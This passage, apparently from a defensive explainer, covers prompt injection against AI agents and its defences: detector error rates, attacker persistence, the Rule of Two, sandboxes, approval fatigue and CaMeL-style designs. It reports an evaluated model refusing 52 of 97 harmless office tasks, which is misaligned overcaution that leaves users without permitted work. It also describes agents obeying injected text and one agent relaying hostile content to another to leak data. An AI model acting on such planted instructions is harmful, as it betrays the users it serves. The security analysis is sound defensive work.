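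As a made-up example for injection, suppose a model rejects 90 per cent of injected instructions and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. If a warning makes the model reject more instructions without improving its ability to tell the two kinds apart, then raising its rejection rate for injections to 99 per cent would also raise its rejection rate for legitimate instructions to about 41 per cent. The gardener's assistant would then often fail to enter a planting date its user had asked for.

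The premise that agents must read strangers' text doesn't hold for every agent. Cline's maintainers, for example, stopped using AI triage because they decided it wasn't worth the risk. But a mail assistant that ignored mail from strangers would miss new customers, and a web assistant that couldn't read strangers' text could hardly work at all.

### Whether anyone can list the channels

The claim that nobody can list the channels is the weakest of the five. The application assembles the context, so every piece of text arrives through code that somebody wrote or installed. A company that limits its agent to a fixed set of tools could use that code to make an inventory of data flows, listing where each piece of text comes from and who can write it. Cline's maintainers would have seen from such an inventory that any GitHub user could write part of Claude's prompt.

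But an inventory of inputs can be correct and still miss an attack. "The address of the current page" would have looked harmless on a list for Comet, because few people would have thought of the part after the # sign. "Test output" would have looked just as harmless before jqwik 1.10.0. A list also goes out of date when a user installs an extension or a tool server changes its descriptions.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that each design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more opportunities. The survey sorts 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and how long an attack takes to unfold, which gives 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. The gaps may be smaller in practice, since the survey includes only 18 papers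 on defences and leaves out most of the unpublished defences that companies use. Chu also categorised the papers without a second person to check the results.

An inventory of channels can easily be wrong about an agent's memory. Chu describes how a document found in a routine web search could alter what an agent remembers and affect an unrelated session weeks later. By then the text would seem to come from the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues' numbering has a related weakness, because the model's own earlier output gets a number that the attention term doesn't suppress. If a looser version of the design let the model summarise a hostile page, an instruction copied into the summary could return with the number given to the model's own output.

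A defence doesn't need a complete list of input channels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool output no authority by default, and an application could treat everything as untrusted unless it came from the developer or the user. A new channel would then start out untrusted even if nobody had anticipated it. This works only if the application correctly identifies the user's own words, which Claude's browser extension failed to do in the ClaudeBleed case. Confirming who sent a message is an ordinary programming task and doesn't require predicting every route that text might take.

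### Automated review

People can't read everything an agent reads, and they don't always notice an attack in what they do read. None of the fifteen people in Kao and colleagues' study identified the instruction planted in a README. Software can check far more text than people can, without lapses from boredom.

Detection tools vary widely in quality. Zhang and colleagues ran five of them on four sets of attacks. PromptGuard missed between 28 and 54 per cent of the attacks, depending on the set, while DataSentinel missed at most 2.3 per cent. The comparison counted only missed attacks, so a tool could have scored well by flagging a lot of harmless text.

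False alarms matter because attacks are rare on most channels. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about 8 web pages per million. If a detector caught all 8 and wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 8 real ones, and people would soon stop reading the alerts. An application could instead drop flagged pages automatically. That would do little harm to a web assistant, but it would be riskier for a company's email, where a dropped message might be a customer's order.

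The reviewer is often a language model too, so an attacker can write text to mislead it, as the sender of the fake Booking.com invoice tried to do. But a reviewer with no tools can do little harm, and the attacker has to get past both the reviewer and the agent. If each failed 5 per cent of the time, independently, one attack in 400 would get past both. The rate would be higher if both models had learned from similar examples and made similar mistakes.

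David C advises against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Automated review covers much of what people can't read, but it adds another judgement that can be wrong.

### What a hundred attempts can do

A small chance of failure can become a large one when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. That chance passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt.

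Large public competitions have tested this kind of persistence. In one that Gray Swan ran in 2025, participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The success rate was roughly 3 per cent per attempt, averaged over strong and weak agents and over skilled and unskilled participants.

The 63 per cent figure is correct only if the attempts are independent. If they are not, the true chance could be higher or lower. Suppose an attack always works on one setup in a hundred and never on the other 99. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but someone who tries 100 times against a single setup has only a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker who sends the same text to 100 different setups has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Email attacks are attractive partly because sending the same text to more setups costs almost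 nothing.

Attackers who see why an attempt failed can also change the next one, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt. Once a wording works against a popular model, it may work against everyone who uses that model in a similar way.

For the same reason, it matters whether a published rate is per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied gives a figure of 0.41 per cent for Mythos 5, from tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the chance of success for each attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56 per cent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the chance per attempt would be around 0.002 per cent. A system card should therefore report results for both one attempt and many.

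Defenders can try to cut the attempts short. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give it away at an early stage. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices a failed attempt with probability q and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + q − pq)

With p at 1 per cent and q at 25 per cent, this comes to about 4 per cent, no matter how many times the attacker tries. That value of q is roughly the rate at which the closed-source models in Khodayari and colleagues' test pointed out an injected instruction, although telling a user about an attack doesn't by itself block the attacker.

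This defence is weak because it relies on the attacker staying out. A stranger can open a new GitHub account, use another email address or send error reports with a key that is public by design. Attackers can also practise where the defender can't see them. Khan tested his attack on his own copy of Cline's repository, as a criminal could have done, and anyone can subscribe to the same assistant as their target. Limits on repeated attempts work best inside a company, where the company can identify who sent each message and a second identity is hard to get.

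### What officials and companies expect

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out its view in a December 2025 post by David C, who writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He calls it a residual risk, one that remains after every precaution and that organisations have to manage in how they design, build and run their systems. Because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, he regards detection, training and the marking of data as attempts to add one afterwards.

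He also describes how slowly the industry dealt with SQL injection, even though a complete fix existed. The attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better defaults followed only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for injection.

OpenAI took much the same position that month when writing about its Atlas browser. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

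Google puts more weight on attackers' ability to adapt. Gavish wrote in April 2026 that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variations on them, retrains its defences, and attacks products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence to measure how much it helps. For urgent threats, it can also change fixed rules, such as when an assistant must ask for confirmation, without waiting to retrain a model.

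OpenAI and Google sell these assistants, so they gain nothing by admitting that they can't promise safety, which makes the admission more credible. They do have an interest in presenting the remaining risk as manageable. Neither the companies nor David C prove that the problem is unsolvable. David C says there is "a good chance" that it is, and his reason applies to current language models. A different architecture could make that reason obsolete, but the model would still need to act on some outside text and not on the rest.

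### Secure enough for which task

The argument needs only some of its five premises. Agents must read outside text and sometimes act on it, and nobody can show that their judgement about when to do so is perfect, so security can't be guaranteed. Even a small remaining weakness matters in practice because attackers can try repeatedly. Limited human review makes mistakes harder to catch, though software can partly compensate, and treating new channels as untrusted makes a complete list of channels less important.

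The conclusion is only that nobody can currently guarantee that an agent will never follow an outsider's text, not that every agent will eventually do so or that the result will be serious. *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) takes its title from the headline of an *Economist* article whose subtitle blames the "lethal trifecta". A system that lacks one of the trifecta's three conditions may still be fooled, but it can't leak private data in the same way.

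The article's example of real abuse also shows that the harm from an attack depends largely on what the system can do. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD turned off its customer service bot after customers found they could make it swear. The bot was insecure by any strict standard, but the result was mostly embarrassment.

Whether an agent is safe enough depends on how often people attack it, how often they succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. If an assistant that only summarises web pages met 100 independent attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success that year. Most users could accept that risk if the result were only some planted text in a summary. Few companies would accept it for an agent that can publish software to thousands of machines. To bring that agent's yearly risk down to 1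 per cent through the model alone, the success rate per attempt would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

Ordinary security doesn't guarantee protection against deception either. Employees fall for false invoices, yet companies still have people pay bills, usually with a second signature for large sums. The comparison is imperfect because one successful prompt may deceive thousands of copies of a model on the same day, while a fraudster has to persuade each employee separately. But it shows that a safe process may still include a decision-maker who can be fooled, as long as a single mistake can't do too much damage. David C advises that when no arrangement can reduce the damage far enough, the task may not suit a language model.

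## Inspecting inputs and limiting what an agent can do

Inspection is meant to stop hostile text before an AI agent acts on it. Containment limits what the agent can do, on the assumption that some of this text will get through.

### Invisible characters and instruction files

Software can detect invisible characters without judging why someone put them there. It can then alert readers to them, as GitHub's warning does, or remove them before the text reaches the model. Removal works even if nobody is paying attention, but some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling needs one to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji need another to hold their parts together. A project whose instruction files are in plain English can reject all invisible characters, but a mail service with Persian-speaking customers has to keep the ones they need.

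A defence that removes too much can also look better than it is. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests usually check only whether the model carried out the planted instruction. A model can pass by treating the instruction as data or by silently leaving it out. If the gardener wants a supplier's email translated, and the email asks her to forward it to her accountant, she needs that sentence translated too. The researchers measured both security and completeness in 48 configurations and found a trade-off between them.

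Someone has to read an instruction file to find a harmful rule written in ordinary text, but Yang and colleagues found that most changes to these files get no real review. A project can treat the files as code by requiring a named person to approve each change and asking contributors to submit it in a separate pull request. An agent that reviews a pull request should load the instruction file from the version the project has already accepted. Otherwise, whoever proposes the change can give the agent instructions. These measures don't protect a developer who downloads a stranger's project, so the agent's software should ask the developer before loading that project's instruction file.

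### Classifiers and their false alarms

A classifier scores a piece of text by how much it resembles known attacks. Articles about prompt injection quote attacks, so they resemble them too. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem in their search of the web. A trained classifier can take the surrounding text into account, but it still has to distinguish a quotation from an attack with the same wording. Its mistakes would affect security teams most, because their mail and bug reports are full of quoted attacks. For these teams, it might be better to withdraw some of the agent's permissions when text is flagged than to block the text. The agent could then still summarise an article, but could not send mail until the task was over.

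Models can make this mistake without a separate classifier. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office tasks based on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The 52 refusals must come from several setups combined, because the model completed 67 of the tasks in the simplest one. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks.

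Classifiers also miss some attacks, and attackers can search for the ones they miss. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the best defences against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of attacks once the attacker could watch the results and revise the text. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so it overstates the average.

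Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. That criticism is fair if the product is the only defence, but catching 95 per cent is still useful when a successful attack can do little damage.

### Finding where strangers' text gets in

Inspection can also start with the tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPSec, a program that reads only the published descriptions of an MCP server's tools. If a tool is described as searching public issues, for example, any working version of it must return text that strangers wrote. MCPSec works out the routes by which such text could reach an agent and describes how someone might exploit each one, for a person to check later.

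Working from descriptions is useful because about 16 per cent of the 18,770 servers in the official registry offer no code to examine, and because testing a live service can mean planting hostile text where other people's agents might read it. People confirmed that 95 of 177 tools from 20 widely used servers were vulnerable. MCPSec had found 94 of those 95, at an average cost of $1.65 per server.

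The study counts a tool as vulnerable if it lets an attacker's text reach the model, whether or not a particular model would obey it. By that standard, almost any tool that fetches web pages is vulnerable, because nobody can remove every possible instruction from a page and leave it readable. The results are more useful for deciding which tools to withhold from an agent that has access to private data.

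### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Removing any one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out) prevents data theft. Blocking every way out is harder than it sounds, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed products with this weakness by blocking the way out, which left the models as easy to fool as before.

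The trifecta concerns only theft. The line in jqwik asked agents to delete files, which requires neither private data nor a way to send it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such damage as well. Under this rule, published that October, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
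- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is a bot that manages an inbox. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, but then it would have to verify each sender and would ignore new correspondents. They could keep it away from the real inbox, but then it would be of little use outside a test. Or they could let it write to trusted recipients on its own and have a person check drafts to anyone else. Most people would choose this last option, because its only drawback is the time spent checking drafts.

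The rule applies to a session, meaning one fresh context. An agent may research a question on the open web and then open internal systems if it first loses its ability to communicate. Long-term memory carries text from one session into another, so a developer who follows the rule has to count memory as untrustworthy input too.

### An agent that sorts bug reports

Suppose the gardener's planting calendar has become popular and she sets up an agent to sort incoming issues. It has these permissions:

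- read every new issue, whoever wrote it
- read a private repository of customers' names and crash records
- label issues and post public replies
- run commands to reproduce a bug
- write to a cache that her release job also loads

An issue filed by a stranger could make this agent publish her customers' records or tamper with the next release. She can prevent those harms in several ways.

| What she removes | Serious harm prevented | Function lost |
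|---|---|---|
| Issues from strangers | Both, as far as strangers are concerned | Sorting the public's reports, which is the agent's purpose |
| The private repository | Publishing customers' records | Matching a report to a customer's crash |
| Public replies, except drafts she approves | Publishing records in a reply, though a command could still send them out | Immediate answers |
| Commands | Tampering with the release | Reproducing bugs |
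| The shared cache | Tampering with the release through the cache | A little speed |

She should give up the shared cache first, because she would hardly miss it. She should also cut off the agent's access to the private repository and look up a crash record herself when a report calls for it. If she wants the agent to keep reproducing bugs, it can run its commands on a temporary machine with no internet connection and no stored passwords. These changes put the things she values most out of the agent's reach.

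The agent's replies still need some care, since a stranger could make it recommend a harmful download in the project's name. She could limit it to a few prepared replies, but her users would lose the tailored answers. The agent could still apply a wrong label, but she can quickly correct that.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

The temporary machine is an example of a sandbox, an environment where software can reach only the files and network addresses it has permission to use. A sandbox protected OpenDevin's user in the README study. However, a sandbox can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it has. Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong email.

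Users also have to turn on some sandboxes themselves, so these mostly protect people who were already worried about security. The security company Sophos describes one in OpenClaw that runs each session's tools in a separate container. OpenClaw's own documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary".

Approval prompts leave the decision to the user. They work well when they are rare and clear, but people who see many of them start to approve without reading. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. Its user would approve legitimate requests for an average of 250 days before seeing a hostile one, and by then approving would be a habit. Care and expertise are not enough to prevent this. Willison (2025) discusses this fatigue in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and recalls that the security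 researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Tallam and Miller suggest that agents ask users for approval less often. Their agent would read open data without asking, seek a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments or outgoing email. This is sensible, but they report no test of it on an agent. Some products have also moved towards fewer approval prompts. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code's "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Fewer prompts mean less fatigue for users, but whatever replaces them has to catch hostile requests.

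### CaMeL, step by step

An agent normally chooses its next action after reading the results of the last one, so hostile text in those results can influence what it does. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published with outside collaborators in 2025, makes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

It builds on an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model has access to tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Suppose the gardener asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting, a request Willison uses as an example. CaMeL handles it as follows:

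1. The privileged model sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the required form, here an email address.
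4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, that record where the address came from and who may see it. Because the address came from an email, it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the gardener already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask her or refuse.

A hostile sentence in the email can't add a step to the program that deletes her files, because the model that wrote the program never saw the sentence. It could still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design did not address this problem, which CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to prevent.

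CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. That appeals to people who doubt training will be enough, including Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's designers. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* quotes him saying that models have improved at telling instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

### When one agent instructs another

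Many products now use a team of agents in which one assigns tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own CaMeL does not protect the team. They asked a coordinating agent to summarise some job applications from a database and have a second agent send the summary to a colleague. A hostile sentence in the database could not change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to the second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request, planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

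The coordinator had turned untrusted text into a trusted instruction by passing it on. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate routes for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data.

They tested both versions in October 2026 on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks per model, all adapted from AgentDojo for teams of agents. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeeded.

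| Model | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL | Tasks: multi-CaMeL | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL | Attacks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (tasks without refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

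The newer models lost much less than the older ones, probably because they write better plans. The pattern wasn't fully consistent, though. On a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points but Fable 5's by about 21.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent learns that it needs another step only after seeing a tool's result, and a fixed program can't add one. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the dates requested and returned data for different dates, and the plan continued without adjusting for the change.

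GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in these tests adding CaMeL would lower its usefulness by 13 to 21 points without making it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that its users don't need CaMeL, because the attacks were a fixed set and all leading models have given way to attackers who adapt. The benefit to these users would be protection against wording that nobody has tried yet. Whether that is worth a failed task in every five or ten depends on what the agent could do if it were fooled.

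### The price of the policies

Those tests ran with CaMeL's policies switched off, so they measured only the protection of the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies on. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as without the policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for all of AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL finished 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system finished 59 but was not quite as secure. Both comparisons come from researchers with a rival design, who may not have set up CaMeL as well as its makers would, but in both, strict policies kept the agent from finishing many tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or add a warning to the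 prompt.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's data tracking that, in some programs, let a value depend on a secret without getting the secret's label. They propose instead a small programming language, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that labels follow the data everywhere. When a task requires it, a program can explicitly mark an outside value as trusted, and a reviewer can see where it did so.

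An agent built in this language, called Randori, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. No label could have distinguished the attack from a legitimate payment, because the user had authorized the agent to pay whomever the file named. Banning such permissions would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the task when the file was genuine.

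### Other designs that followed CaMeL

Some successors to CaMeL try to catch mistakes earlier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's whole program before any tool runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take, looks for one that breaks the rule, and gives that path to the planner so it can repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

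*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the leading models' usual performance.

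A fixed plan also gives less protection when an agent operates through a screen. An attacker can't add a step, but a misleading picture can make the quarantined model misjudge the situation, so that the agent follows a branch the planner prepared for a different one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies offer little help because they rely on actions with a clear meaning, such as "send email", and "click here" could mean anything.

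### Layers in Google Workspace

In Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar, Google both inspects inputs and limits what Gemini can do. Gavish describes fixed rules, classifiers, checks by language models, and training that makes Gemini less likely to obey injected text. The fixed rules set when Gemini must ask for confirmation, how it treats web addresses, and which tools it may use one after another.

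In a demonstration by Nassi and colleagues, instructions hidden in a calendar invitation led Gemini to open a flat's windows. A classifier might recognise such instructions, or Gemini might ignore them. If both failed, a rule could still stop Gemini from operating the windows in response to a question about the calendar, or require the user to confirm the command first. Clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past such a rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the text of the invitation.

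Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate and assign someone to deal with it. Gavish writes that Google now generates 75 per cent more artificial attack data for training and testing. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks get past all the layers.

Chu argues for layers on theoretical grounds, because a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. A filter on web pages, for instance, won't detect an altered memory. This argument applies only to detection, however, and a block on outgoing data limits the damage from either attack without detecting it.

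### Who has to do the work

Only a model's developer can train it to resist injected text. Tool makers know what their tools return and what damage those tools can do, and designs like CaMeL depend on that knowledge. A planner can't write a program in advance without a specification of the exact form of each tool's results. The proof by Garby and colleagues also assumes that the tools' developer has labelled every source of data correctly and added a check before every sensitive action.

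The organisation that deploys an agent decides which combination of tools and permissions the agent gets. Cline's maintainers could have kept their triage agent away from the release job's cache, and neither the model's developer nor GitHub could have made that decision for them. Setting these limits is a lot of work in a large company. Tallam and Miller warn that separate policies for hundreds of tools will eventually duplicate and contradict each other, and recommend keeping the rules in one place.

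Users decide what to ask for and, in many products, which tools to connect. Willison argues that vendors can't protect people who mix tools from different makers, because each tool may be safe on its own but unsafe in combination. That is true of the tool makers, but the application that connects the tools can check the whole combination. Meta suggests that each tool's label could list which of Meta's three properties the tool adds. An application could then refuse a tool that would add the third property, or ask for approval first.

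Vendors have often left the remaining work to users, as Cursor and GitHub did with hidden text in rules files. But users can't judge what is hidden from them, and even Cursor's approval dialog omitted part of what the agent was about to send.

The vendors are right that some decisions belong to the user. Only the gardener knows whether she wants to send her customer list to a new accountant. But she can answer that question only if the approval prompt shows the list and the recipient and states that she has never written to this address before. If it only asks whether to allow the "send email" tool, she can't tell what would be sent or to whom. She also can't be expected to know whether the idea came from her own request or from a line in somebody's invoice, but the software that assembled the context could have recorded that.

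A company can employ people to make these choices, but someone who installs an assistant at home usually gets the vendor's default settings. For that person, the defaults provide most of the protection that a company would get from its security department.
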